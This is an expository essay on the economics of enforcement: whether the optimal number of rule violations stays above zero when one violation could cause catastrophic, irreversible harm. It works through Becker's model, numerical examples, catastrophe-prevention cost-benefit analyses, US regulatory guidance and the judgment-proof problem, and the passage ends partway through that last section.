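# Is there an optimal nonzero level of violations when one violation could be catastrophic and irreversible?

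## Why the economics of enforcement accepts some violations

The economics of law enforcement studies how much a society should spend on catching people who break its rules, and how severely it should punish those it catches. Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham wrote on the subject in the eighteenth century, but economists then mostly neglected it until the late 1960s, as Polinsky and Shavell recount in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005). The economist Gary Becker revived the subject in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. He asked how much money and punishment a society should use to enforce a given law, then put the same question in a form he admitted was stranger: "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?"

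Becker concluded that the optimal number of offenses is usually above zero. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, Fleury's (2019) encyclopedia entry on the essay, explains that crime harms society and fighting it uses resources, so there is an optimal amount of crime. Most people will accept this for shoplifting or speeding once they consider what it would cost to police every aisle and road. It is much less obvious when a single violation, perhaps an undetected one, could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Whether the result applies there depends on its assumptions.

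A violation is an act that breaks a rule, whether or not harm follows, so running a red light at an empty crossing counts. The violation rate, n, is the expected number of violations a year. When n is well below one, it is close to the probability that any violation happens that year, so a rate of 0.01 means roughly a 1 percent chance. The harm per violation, h, is the expected loss from one violation. Prevention cost is everything a society gives up to hold violations at a given rate, including police and prisons, false alarms, and lawful activity that people abandon because the rules make it too much trouble. The optimal level of violations is the rate at which total harm plus prevention cost is lowest.

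### Becker's loss function

If deterrence were all that mattered, the problem would be easy. Catch nearly everybody, punish them by more than they gained, and offenses fall almost at will, as Becker pointed out. But catching and punishing people is expensive. In 1965 the United States spent more than $3 billion on police and courts, which came to about $500 for each major felony reported, and roughly another $1 billion on prisons, probation and parole. So he put the losses from crime and the losses from fighting it into one expression:

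L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

The aim is to minimize L, the total loss to society. O is the number of offenses, which is the same as the violation rate n. D(O) is the net damage from those offenses, or the harm to everyone else minus the offenders' gains. C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting people. It rises with the detection probability p (the chance that the authorities catch and punish a violator) and with O, because more offenses make more work.

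The last term is the cost of punishment. Becker measures the size of each punishment, the sanction f, in money. For a prison term, f is the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value he puts on his lost freedom. If there are O offenses and a fraction p of them end in conviction, the courts impose pO punishments. Each one costs the offender f and society as a whole b times f. For a fine, b is about zero because the money is only transferred from the offender to others. For prison, b is above one because the cost to society includes both the prisoner's loss and the guards' pay.

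The authorities don't choose O directly. They choose p and f, and would-be offenders respond, committing fewer offenses when capture is likelier or punishment heavier. The punishment that makes L smallest has to satisfy

D′ + C′ = −bpf(1 − 1/ε)

where D′ and C′ are the net damage and the enforcement cost that one more offense adds, and ε is the percentage by which offenses fall when punishment rises by 1 percent. This looks worse than it is. Suppose judges shorten sentences just enough to let one more offense happen. Society bears the damage from that offense and the cost of dealing with it, which is the left side. In return, every convict serves less time. If offenses respond only weakly to sentences (ε below one), the total punishment bill goes down, and the right side is that saving. When an extra offense costs less than the shorter sentences save, the sentences were too harsh; when it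 costs more, they were too lenient. The condition for detection has the same form, except that letting one more offense through by policing less also saves money on police.

If an extra offense does more damage, both the probability of conviction (p) and the severity of punishment (f) should rise, and the optimal number of offenses falls. Becker checked this against American figures for seven major felonies and found that the more serious ones carried higher conviction rates and longer prison terms.

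### Two reasons for stopping short of zero

A positive optimum can come out of this expression for two quite separate reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

Some violations do more good than harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that can either haul a pollutant to a disposal site or dump it and harm other people. If the fine equals the harm, the firm will dump only when hauling would cost more than the harm, and in those cases dumping is the better outcome. They also mention someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. Even if policing were free, society would still want a few violations like these. Economists who defend this view call them "efficient crimes", and *Should Offenders’ Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli 2021) uses the term in its account of the dispute over them.

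The other reason is that preventing the remaining offenses may cost more than the harm they would do. This holds even if every one of them is a pure loss with no offsetting gain, so it is the reason that matters for acts nobody wants committed.

Becker found that when neither reason applies, the best policy is to set punishments high enough to eliminate every offense. This is the case where catching, convicting and punishing people costs nothing and each offense does more harm than the offender gains. In his closing remarks he went further, saying that minimizing the social loss would amount to "deterring all offenses causing great damage" if enforcement against them were relatively cheap. Even in the field's founding text, then, the optimal level of crime can be zero, depending on the cost of enforcement and on how the harm from an offense compares with the offender's gain.

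Becker's model also seldom gives zero as the optimum because he restricted how enforcement costs could rise, in order to keep the solution away from "corners", meaning optima at exactly zero violations. He thought two of the three restrictions rather plausible and the third much less so. In an appendix, he conceded that he could offer no evidence for the strong form of the third, which assumes that the cost of raising the detection rate doesn't depend on the number of offenses. These restrictions hardly matter for ordinary crime, because nobody expects the best number of burglaries to be zero, but they mean that his model doesn't prove the optimum is always above zero.

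### Whether the offender's gain should count

George Stigler, another Chicago economist, accepted most of this but doubted that society places any value on what a murderer, rapist or arsonist gains from the crime. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), which first appeared in 1970, he allowed that an arsonist does warm the neighboring houses, but he thought such gains too rare and too small to justify limiting punishment. He argued that punishment should be limited because a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

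Having set aside offenders' gains, Stigler called cost the one decisive reason for forgoing complete enforcement. Enough policemen could identify almost every speeding car. The hunts for the men behind Britain's Great Train Robbery and for Martin Luther King's killer suggested to him that few crimes by sane people could escape detection if the state were willing to pay. It mostly isn't, and "only in crimes of enormous importance will such expenditures be approached". One of the two papers that started the field therefore includes an exception for extreme stakes, though Stigler expects spending only to approach the level required and does not say how close it would come.

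He also counted wrongful convictions as a harm of enforcement, though budgets leave them out. An agency could catch most of the guilty if it were willing to convict many innocent people. Those convictions are harmful in themselves, undermine confidence in the courts, and weaken deterrence, since a person who may go to prison anyway has less reason to obey the law.

Economists have continued to disagree about whether to count offenders' gains, and Miceli sets out the positions. Lewin and Trumbull held that calling an act criminal already implies that it has no social value. David Friedman answered that economists who begin by sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving assume the moral conclusions they were supposed to derive. Shavell took a middle position, in which society discounts the pleasure somebody takes in a victim's suffering but may well count a speeding driver's benefit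 from arriving on time. Most of the literature treats the choice as one of degree, since leaving gains out only means more enforcement, but the difference can be large. Without gains, the only reason to tolerate any violations is the cost of preventing them, and Polinsky and Shavell say in a footnote that excluding gains would make society want "greater, possibly complete, deterrence".

### Acts that are undesirable in every case

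An optimal level above zero seems to make sense for pollution, where some amount is worth having, but not for theft. The legal scholar Alex Raskolnikov drew this line in The Regulatory Review's *Understanding Irredeemably Inefficient Acts* (2013). He listed theft, price fixing, market manipulation and similar conduct as "inefficient in any form, at any level, and in all circumstances", which means the ideal amount of such conduct is none.

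Even when every violation does more harm than good, the best achievable number of violations may be above zero. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, studied acts for which no offender gains more than the victims lose, with tax evasion as a leading example, and found that deterring everyone is often not worth the cost. If fines had no upper limit, the state could deter everyone at almost no cost by catching very few offenders and imposing enormous fines on them. But a fine can't exceed what the offender owns, so the state has to spend money on catching more of them.

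Kaplow's numerical examples show how strongly the best policy depends on the cost of detection. Each act does harm of 1, and each person owns 12. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from the act, and one in ten would gain 1, so nobody's gain exceeds the harm. People dislike risk. To deter everyone, the authorities must catch about 4 percent of violators and take everything they own. In the first example that costs 0.0000024 per person, and deterring everyone is the best policy. In the second, detection is around 390,000 times more expensive and the acts are unchanged. Catching 4 percent now costs more than 0.94 per person, nearly as much as the harm it averts, and deterring nobody would be better. Catching about 0.6 percent of violators is better still. It costs around 0.0005 per person and deters the nine in ten who would gain little, but not the remaining tenth.

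In the first example, the best policy also stops the people who gain exactly 1, even though their violations do no net harm. Anyone who keeps violating faces a small chance of ruin, which Kaplow counts as a loss, and if nobody violates, nobody bears that risk. The paper therefore shows that partial deterrence can be right for acts that are never desirable, and also that complete deterrence can be right where a simpler calculation would recommend only partial deterrence.

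Polinsky and Shavell give the general argument for accepting some harmful violations. If enforcement is strict enough that people offend only when they gain at least as much as they harm, relaxing it slightly adds only offenders whose gain almost equals the harm. The net loss from their offenses is close to zero and smaller than the saving on enforcement, so some relaxation is worthwhile. This is a good argument, but it depends on there being people whose gain is close to the harm. If the harm from an act far exceeds anything anyone could gain by it, there are no such people, and the first additional offense causes a serious net loss. The case for allowing that offense then has to rest on how steeply the cost of prevention rises.

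In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2013), Raskolnikov adds two costs of enforcing a rule against acts that are always bad. Stricter rules push the remaining violators to spend more on evasion, and they burden honest people whose conduct looks the same from outside. His example is a broker who trades in a client's account. The broker may be churning, which means trading only to run up commissions, or doing the job properly, and the trade looks the same to an observer. Both costs belong in prevention cost, even though they don't appear in a police budget.

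### A worked example

Suppose each violation does h = $10,000 of harm, and holding violations to n a year costs K/n, where K = $100 million is the yearly cost of holding them to one. Halving the number of violations then doubles the cost of prevention. The example leaves out offenders' gains, so only the cost of prevention can justify allowing any violations.

| Violations a year (n) | Harm (h × n) | Prevention cost (K/n) | Total |
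|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $4 million | $250,000 | $4.25 million |
| 200 | $2 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 100 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 50 | $500,000 | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 10 | $100,000 | $10 million | $10.1 million |
| 1 | $10,000 | $100 million | $100.01 million |

The total cost of harm and prevention is hn + K/n. It is lowest where h = K/n², which gives n = √(K/h), or 100 violations a year, with $1 million of harm and $1 million of prevention. Cutting violations from 101 to 100 is worthwhile because it costs about $9,900 and avoids $10,000 of harm, but cutting them from 100 to 99 would cost about $10,100 to avoid the same amount. Cutting them from 100 to one would cost an extra $99 million to avoid $990,000 of harm.

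Harm and prevention cost come out equal here only because of the formula K/n. In general, the cost of the last step of prevention should equal the harm it avoids. Stigler complained that real agencies rarely make this comparison. The Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants for mislabeled furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, but it could not tell whether that was too much inspection or too little. The Secret Service put the public's losses from counterfeit money in fiscal 1967 at about $1.66 million, and it spent perhaps $8.5 million that year on keeping them down. Spending five times the remaining loss may be right. The test is whether one more dollar of enforcement would have reduced the counterfeit money in circulation by a dollar.

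The formula K/n also makes the cost of preventing every violation infinite, so the optimum can't be zero. The example can't show whether real prevention costs behave this way, which is an empirical question.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

A harm is catastrophic when the loss is far larger than any violator could pay for and large relative to a whole society. It is irreversible when no later spending, compensation or change of policy can undo it. A harm can be one without the other. Murder is irreversible, but societies survive it. A banking collapse can cost a country a large part of a year's income, but the country can still recover within a decade.

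Most violations that could cause a catastrophe probably won't. Let q, the catastrophe chance, be the probability that one violation causes the catastrophe, and let H, the catastrophe loss, be the size of the loss if it does. Then the expected harm from a violation is h = qH, which fits how Polinsky and Shavell interpret h when harm is uncertain. If q is one in a billion and H is $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10,000, as before, and the optimum is again 100 violations a year. By this measure, the society is no worse off than one that loses $10,000 a hundred times every year, though it loses nothing in almost every year and has about a one in ten million chance each year of losing $10 trillion.

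The argument about offenders' gains still applies at these stakes, because the calculation compares the gain with the expected harm, h, rather than the full harm, H. If a firm saves $50,000 by skipping a precaution and the expected harm is $10,000, the violation counts as a net benefit of $40,000 in Becker's D(O), even though the firm has put $10 trillion at risk.

The first of Becker's assumptions that a catastrophe puts in doubt is that losses average out. He computes the cost of punishment on the condition that there are a fairly large number of independent offenses, and the same condition makes D(O), the yearly harm from offenses, roughly predictable. In a footnote, he noted that few offenses strike any one person, so that person's losses vary widely around the average, and the loss function would need an extra term for someone who dislikes risk. He thought society as a whole did not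 have this problem, but a society exposed to one enormous loss does, much like the single victim in the footnote.

Becker started from a general measure of social loss and then, for convenience, set it equal to the sum of real income lost. This works when losses are small relative to the economy, but losing half of national income at once is plausibly much worse than fifty separate losses of 1 percent with time to recover between them. He also assumed that people agree on the size of the damages, while granting that reasonable people often don't. Fines deter only up to what the offender can pay, a limit he recognized and addressed with imprisonment.

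Irreversibility also undermines the idea that payment can put things right. Becker favored fines partly because at the margin they "fully compensate victims and restore the status quo ante". He considered the objection that no sum of money makes up for a murder or a rape, and said it had obvious merit, but treated it as a special case of offenders being unable to afford the harm they do. The two problems are not quite the same, because someone richer can still repay a bankrupt thief's victim, but nobody can repay a person who has been killed.

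The calculation also depends on being able to correct mistakes, because nobody starts out with good estimates of damage, enforcement cost or how offenders respond. Becker expected errors in estimating harm to shrink with experience. Stigler liked that a legislature can adjust an enforcement budget a little every year without rewriting the law. Both assume that a society can set the wrong rate, see what happens and try again. In the worked example, such a mistake is cheap. If the true harm per violation is $40,000 rather than $10,000, the right rate is 50 a year, and tolerating 100 wastes $1 million a year until somebody notices. When the harm is both catastrophic and irreversible, the catastrophe may be the first clear evidence that the rate was too high.

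## The case for a very small but nonzero optimum

Someone can agree that the catastrophe would cost trillions of dollars or kill billions of people and still conclude that the best violation rate is slightly above zero.

Becker's model allows two reasons for tolerating violations: some do more good than harm, and preventing the rest may cost too much. Catastrophic stakes remove the idea of an efficient violation. If breaking a rule would do $10 trillion of harm, nobody gains anything close to that by breaking it, so every violation is a loss. (This holds only where the expected harm is enormous, and not just the harm if the worst happens.)

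Prevention still has a cost, which probably rises as violations become rarer, because the cheapest measures are taken first and the remaining violators are the hardest to find. At some point another measure costs more than the reduction in risk is worth, even when the risk is catastrophic.

### The example at catastrophic stakes

Only the harm per violation, h, has to change in the worked example. It is now $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. Prevention still costs K/n a year, with K = $100 million.

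| Violations a year (n) | Expected harm (h × n) | Prevention cost (K/n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1.001 trillion |
| 0.01 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $110 billion |
| 0.00316 | $31.6 billion | $31.6 billion | $63.2 billion |
| 0.001 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $110 billion |
| 0.0001 | $1 billion | $1 trillion | $1.001 trillion |

The optimum is n = √(K/h) = 0.00316 violations a year, or about one in 316 years. At that rate, society spends $31.6 billion a year on prevention and still bears the same amount in expected harm. When each violation did $10,000 of harm, it spent $1 million a year on prevention. Cutting the rate to one violation in 1,000 years would avoid another $21.6 billion of expected harm a year but cost another $68.4 billion.

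A rate this low is best read as a probability of about 0.3 percent that a violation happens in a given year. Becker asked how many offenses society should permit, and here permitting them means accepting that risk, rather than letting a known violation go ahead. If the police learn that somebody is about to commit a violation, stopping it is worth almost any expense, because the violation would do $10 trillion of harm. The optimum only limits how much society spends on looking for violations when it has no particular reason to suspect anyone.

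A yearly chance of one in 316 adds up to about 27 percent over a century, which is a large part of the case for tolerating no violations. The positive optimum also depends on the formula K/n, which makes reaching zero infinitely expensive. If a ban could end every violation for $50 billion a year, it would cost less than the lowest total in the table, and zero would be the cheapest rate. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore support a target of zero, but its defenders expect this to be rare because they expect the last reductions to be very expensive.

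### Violations and catastrophes

Most dangerous violations don't cause a catastrophe, although we have assumed so far that every violation does. A laboratory worker who skips a containment step has broken a rule, but an epidemic starts only if a pathogen escapes, infects someone and then spreads.

Suppose one violation in 1,000 causes the catastrophe (q = 0.001), and the loss H is still $10 trillion. The expected harm per violation is then qH = $10 billion, and the optimum is √($100 million / $10 billion) = 0.1 violations a year, or one a decade. At that rate, there would be 0.0001 catastrophes a year, or one every 10,000 years on average.

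| Chance that a violation causes the catastrophe (q) | Expected harm per violation (h) | Optimal violations a year | Catastrophes a year | Prevention cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $10 trillion | 0.00316 | 0.00316 | $31.6 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.0001 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $10,000 | 100 | 0.0000001 | $1 million |

As q falls, the optimal rate of violations rises, but the resulting rate of catastrophes falls. The optimal violation rate is √(K/(qH)), and multiplying it by q gives a catastrophe rate of √(qK/H). When q falls by a factor of 1,000, violations rise by a factor of about 32 and catastrophes fall by the same factor. If q is 1 in 1,000, a regulator that accepts a breach every ten years is accepting a catastrophe every 10,000 years on average, rather than every ten.

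Society can also spend money on making violations less dangerous, for example by adding a second barrier or a way to contain the damage. At the optimum, harm and prevention together cost 2√(KqH), which is $2 billion a year when q is 0.001. A safeguard that halved q would reduce this to about $1.41 billion, so it would be worth up to about $590 million a year. Part of that saving would come from searching less intensively for violators, since each violation would be less dangerous.

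### What a government should spend

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of reasoning to the United States, using real figures. They wrote partly for longtermists, whose main concern is humanity's long-term future and who often argue that extinction would be terrible above all because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley leave those lives out and ask what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify.

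They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance over a century at about 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, 3 percent for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and 10 percent for one from AI. If the risks are independent, these figures combine to at least 17 percent a century, or about 1.85 percent a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

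Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control work, and AI safety research. The items they price total $319.6 billion over a decade, and they allow for up to $400 billion. They assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion kills at least five-ninths of Americans if everyone faces the same risk. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole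 benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so counting only them, the benefit is $517 billion, still well above the cost.

Those inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and discount at 3 percent, the ratio is over 20.

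The reduction in risk is the weakest input. To make 0.1 percentage points plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That makes the claim easier to picture, but it isn't evidence. But the package could reduce risk by a good deal less than they assume and still be worth buying. It breaks even at about 0.062 points on the cautious inputs, and at about 0.025 points with the higher value of life and lower discount rate.

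Shulman and Thornley's argument is stronger for pandemics, because it doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented event. Economists have put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost.

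This spending would not reduce the risk to zero. If the chance of catastrophe over the decade starts at 1.85 percent, the package leaves it at 1.75 percent on the cautious assumption and 1.35 percent on the one they prefer. They want the government to also fund every other measure that passes the test, but the test limits how much it should spend. On their cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

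They contrast this with a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelming. Such a policy could require sealed, self-sustaining underground colonies, paid for by cutting Social Security and medical care, and they doubt that any democracy would keep it up. This objection is political and does not settle whether some losses are too large to weigh against other goods.

The money needed to reduce violations further could save lives elsewhere, so stopping at a nonzero level doesn't necessarily put money ahead of lives. In the worked example, going from one violation in 316 years to one in 1,000 costs an extra $68.4 billion a year and averts $21.6 billion of expected harm. If the government has other projects that save a life for $11.8 million each, the $68.4 billion would save about 5,800 people a year, while the averted harm is worth about 1,800 lives at that price. This is probably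 the best argument for a nonzero optimum, because someone who cares only about saving lives can accept it.

Richard Posner, a federal judge who did much to bring economics into American law, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. One of his cases was particle accelerators, which some scientists had suggested might have a tiny chance of producing a "strangelet", a structure of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere.

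If extinction has a finite cost, a regulator can weigh the risk of it against an experiment's benefits. At Posner's minimum of $600 trillion, a one in ten million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $60 million, and a one in a billion chance has one of $600,000. An experiment with net benefits of $10 million should go ahead at the lower risk but not at the higher one. If the cost is infinite, a mere suggestion that an experiment could end the world is enough to forbid it, which Phillips-Robins treats as a sign that something has gone wrong. Posner's minimum now looks low, because at $7 million a life, the deaths of 330 million Americans alone would cost about $2,300 trillion.

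### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government may be making a mistake if it averts every catastrophe that would be worth averting if considered alone. They measure the benefit of removing a threat as the largest share of its consumption that a society would permanently give up to be rid of it. The cost is the permanent tax on consumption needed to pay for removing it.

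A society might face two threats, a plague and a flood. Removing the plague is worth 60 percent of consumption and costs 20 percent. Removing the flood is worth 20 percent and costs 10 percent. Each removal passes a cost-benefit test, but the society should remove only the plague.

People would pay 20 percent of their consumption to remove the flood if the plague still threatened them. The plague makes them poorer in expectation, and a given percentage loss hurts poorer people more. Once the plague is gone, they can expect to be richer, so removing the flood is worth only about 4 percent of their consumption, while the price is still 10 percent.

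In this calculation, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When η is 3, as it is here, giving up a share x of consumption lowers welfare by a proportion 1/(1 − x)² − 1. On this scale, removing the plague has a benefit of 5.25 and a cost of 0.56; removing the flood has a benefit of 0.56 and a cost of 0.23. Martin and Pindyck prove that benefits on this scale add while costs multiply, so the best policy maximizes (1 + total benefits) divided by the product of (1 + each cost).

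| Policy | 1 + benefits | Product of costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Remove the flood | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Remove the plague | 6.25 | 1.56 | 4.00 |
| Remove both | 6.81 | 1.93 | 3.53 |

Many small threats can create the same problem. Suppose a society faces many identical threats, and removing each is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Each removal passes the usual test of being worth more than it costs, but removing 100 threats would take 78 percent of consumption. Martin and Pindyck find that the society should remove only 17 if η = 2, and only six if η = 4.

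The ordinary test is still right when the threats and the costs, even added together, are small relative to the economy. It is also right for threats of any size when η is 1, though economists in finance and macroeconomics usually put η between 2 and 5. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost well under 1 percent of American consumption a year, so this problem barely affects it. The plague and the flood also only reduce consumption, and growth then resumes from a lower level. Martin and Pindyck discuss catastrophes that kill people as an extension, but growth cannot resume after extinction.

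Their result is awkward for anyone who wants to prevent every catastrophe, since money and effort spent on one threat can't be spent on another. But the society in the example still eliminates the plague completely, because it can do so at a fixed price that is low enough, so the result isn't simply an argument for leaving some of each risk in place.

A single threat has a nonzero optimum only if the last part of the reduction in risk is worth less, or costs more, than the first part. In Martin and Pindyck's formulas, the last part is worth less. Halving the chance of the plague would be worth about 47 percent of consumption and ending it 60 percent, so the second half adds only about 13 points. They also consider costs that rise ever more steeply as the chance approaches zero, and in that case the best policy always stops short of complete prevention. The formula K/n rests on much the same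 assumption.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Finding the optimum requires values for q and H, but for many catastrophes nobody has good estimates, and experience improves them slowly. Suppose a regulator has seen ten violations in a century and no catastrophe. The chance of that outcome is 99 percent if q is one in 1,000 and 90 percent if q is one in 100, so the record barely helps to tell the two apart. The difference matters because the optimal violation rate is 0.1 a year in the first case and about 0.03 in the second.

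Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who say that we mislead ourselves and others when we use probabilities to describe catastrophic pandemics or nuclear annihilation, and that we can talk about them only in stories.

His reply builds on Milton Friedman's point that people who decline to put a number on a risk still act as if they had. Someone who can't say how likely a subway attack is must still decide whether to take the subway. A policymaker who does nothing about a danger has also bet that acting wouldn't be worth it.

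The worked example shows how to calculate the bet. A society that spends S a year on prevention gets a violation rate of K/S, which is the best rate only if h, the expected harm per violation, equals S²/K. Spending $1 million a year is right if h is $10,000. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, q is then one in a billion. Spending $1 billion a year is right if q is one in 1,000. A minister who leaves the budget at $1 million because he considers the probability unknowable has made the same choice as one who is confident that it's one in a billion.

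But a budget implies only the product of q and H, not the value of either. It also reveals people's beliefs only if they set it to match those beliefs, and habit and lobbying strongly influence real budgets. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule make a deeper objection, that probabilities elicited from people in this way lack "any credible epistemic warrant". The philosopher Jon Elster gives the example of a political scientist pressed for the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could give a number, but probably no one would act on it.

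Phillips-Robins answers that since some estimate is unavoidable, we should make better ones. That seems right as a reply to people who refuse to estimate, but it doesn't make the estimates any good. He accepts part of this, and wants agencies to make a plausible case in words whenever their figures depend on a very small chance of a very large loss.

In the example, a bad guess about h costs less than one might fear, because the optimum depends on the square root of h. Suppose a society believes that h is $10 trillion when it is really $100 trillion. It will allow one violation in 316 years, and harm and prevention will together cost it $348 billion a year, about 74 percent more than the $200 billion under the best policy. Even this rough guess is much better than ignoring the danger and keeping to 100 violations a year, which would bring expected losses of $10,000 trillion a year, far more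 than the world produces.

Guessing ten times too high also raises the total by 74 percent, but the society wastes money on prevention and can cut the budget later. If it guesses ten times too low, it runs about three times the optimal chance of a catastrophe.

### What American regulators have to do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's office, sets out how federal agencies should analyze new regulations in a document called Circular A-4. The version in force dates from 2003, when OMB said it would require formal probability analysis for rules with an economic impact of more than $1 billion. Agencies therefore have instructions on handling uncertainty, but Phillips-Robins thought they lacked explicit guidance on catastrophic and existential risks, and in 2022 he proposed an amendment to add it. He wrote that no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation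 had tried to calculate the value of mitigating pandemics or preventing bioterrorist attacks.

OMB rewrote the circular in 2023. In its draft, OMB told agencies to count effects on people abroad, whereas the 2003 version focuses on citizens and residents of the United States, with other effects reported separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). LawAI (2023), which had published Phillips-Robins's paper, urged OMB to also include catastrophic and existential risks, even those far in the future, and to give more guidance on irreversible outcomes. OMB released the final version in November 2023 with a default discount rate of 2 percent, and agencies began using it for proposed rules in March 2024, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

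The new circular lasted less than a year. In an executive order published in February 2025, President Trump told OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025), and OMB did so on February 12. In April, OMB director Vought (2025) restored the 1992 version of the separate guidelines for federal programs in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further change to Circular A-4 up to late June 2026.

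Going back to the old rules lowers the estimated benefit of preventing catastrophes, but not by enough to reverse Shulman and Thornley's conclusion. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, which answers agencies' questions about those rules, calls for results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation already uses 7 percent and counts only American lives, which gives a benefit of $646 billion. At 2 percent the benefit would be about $1.04 trillion. Both figures exceed the $400 billion cost.

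Other parts of Trump's order matter more. An agency that proposes a new regulation must name at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the new regulations finalized in fiscal 2025 had to have a combined cost "significantly less than zero", counting the savings from repeals. Both requirements limit costs regardless of benefits. A rule that prevented a catastrophe could pass a cost-benefit test and still fail because the agency couldn't find enough savings elsewhere. Trump exempted regulations on national and homeland security, which would cover some such rules, and let OMB's director grant other exemptions.

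Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, report that since January 2025 the administration has also directed agencies to repeal or cut back existing regulations based on whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. An agency that follows this direction could repeal a safety rule without estimating the risk that the rule was reducing.

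## The case for stopping dangerous acts before they happen

A government that settles on one violation in 316 years still needs a way to get the rate that low. In Becker's model, it catches and punishes some violators to deter others. Someone could accept the cost-benefit calculation, with its target slightly above zero, and still doubt that punishment can reach that target when the harm is catastrophic. The alternative is to prevent the act, either by making it impossible or by allowing it only with permission.

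Becker preferred fines but conceded that they "cannot be relied on exclusively whenever the harm exceeds the resources of offenders". He would even have redefined a crime as an act whose harm the offender couldn't pay for. By that definition, every violation that causes a $10 trillion loss is a crime, since nobody can pay for it.

### Offenders who cannot pay

Lawyers call people judgment proof when they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this changes their behavior. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability, because he loses everything either way.

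People and firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile, and they take too little care. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. If the possible loss is $10 billion, the utility bears only 1 percent of it. It will therefore spend a dollar on precautions only if that dollar prevents at least $100 of expected harm, even though society benefits whenever the dollar prevents more than $1 of harm.

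The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident he causes; under a negligence rule, he pays only if he was careless. Suppose the utility can cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent by spending $1.5 million. Under strict liability, this lowers its expected payment from $2 million to $1 million, so it doesn't spend the money. Under a negligence rule, the precaution frees it from liability and saves the full $2 million, so it does. Shavell concluded that the problem is less severe under negligence, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that in most cases it isn't.

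For a rare catastrophe, the choice of rule hardly matters. If a $10 trillion loss has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year, a precaution that halves the chance is worth $50 million a year to society. But the utility's own expected loss is $1,000 a year, so it won't spend more than that under either rule.

Insurance could help, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. The state can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. This works well if the insurer can see how careful its customers are and charge them accordingly. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance may make things worse if the insurer can't do this. A utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of coverage no longer has its own $200 million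 at risk, so it may cut back on training its operators. No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, so the insurer, like the utility, would have reason to ignore most of the harm.

Shavell considered several other remedies and found a limit to each. The state could bar firms without large assets from risky activities, but that would exclude a chemical company that can easily pay for the $100,000 of harm it causes on average but not the several million it might cause at worst. It could make parent companies liable, but that helps only if they have money and some control over the subsidiary. The threat of prison deters people who have no money to lose, but prison is expensive.

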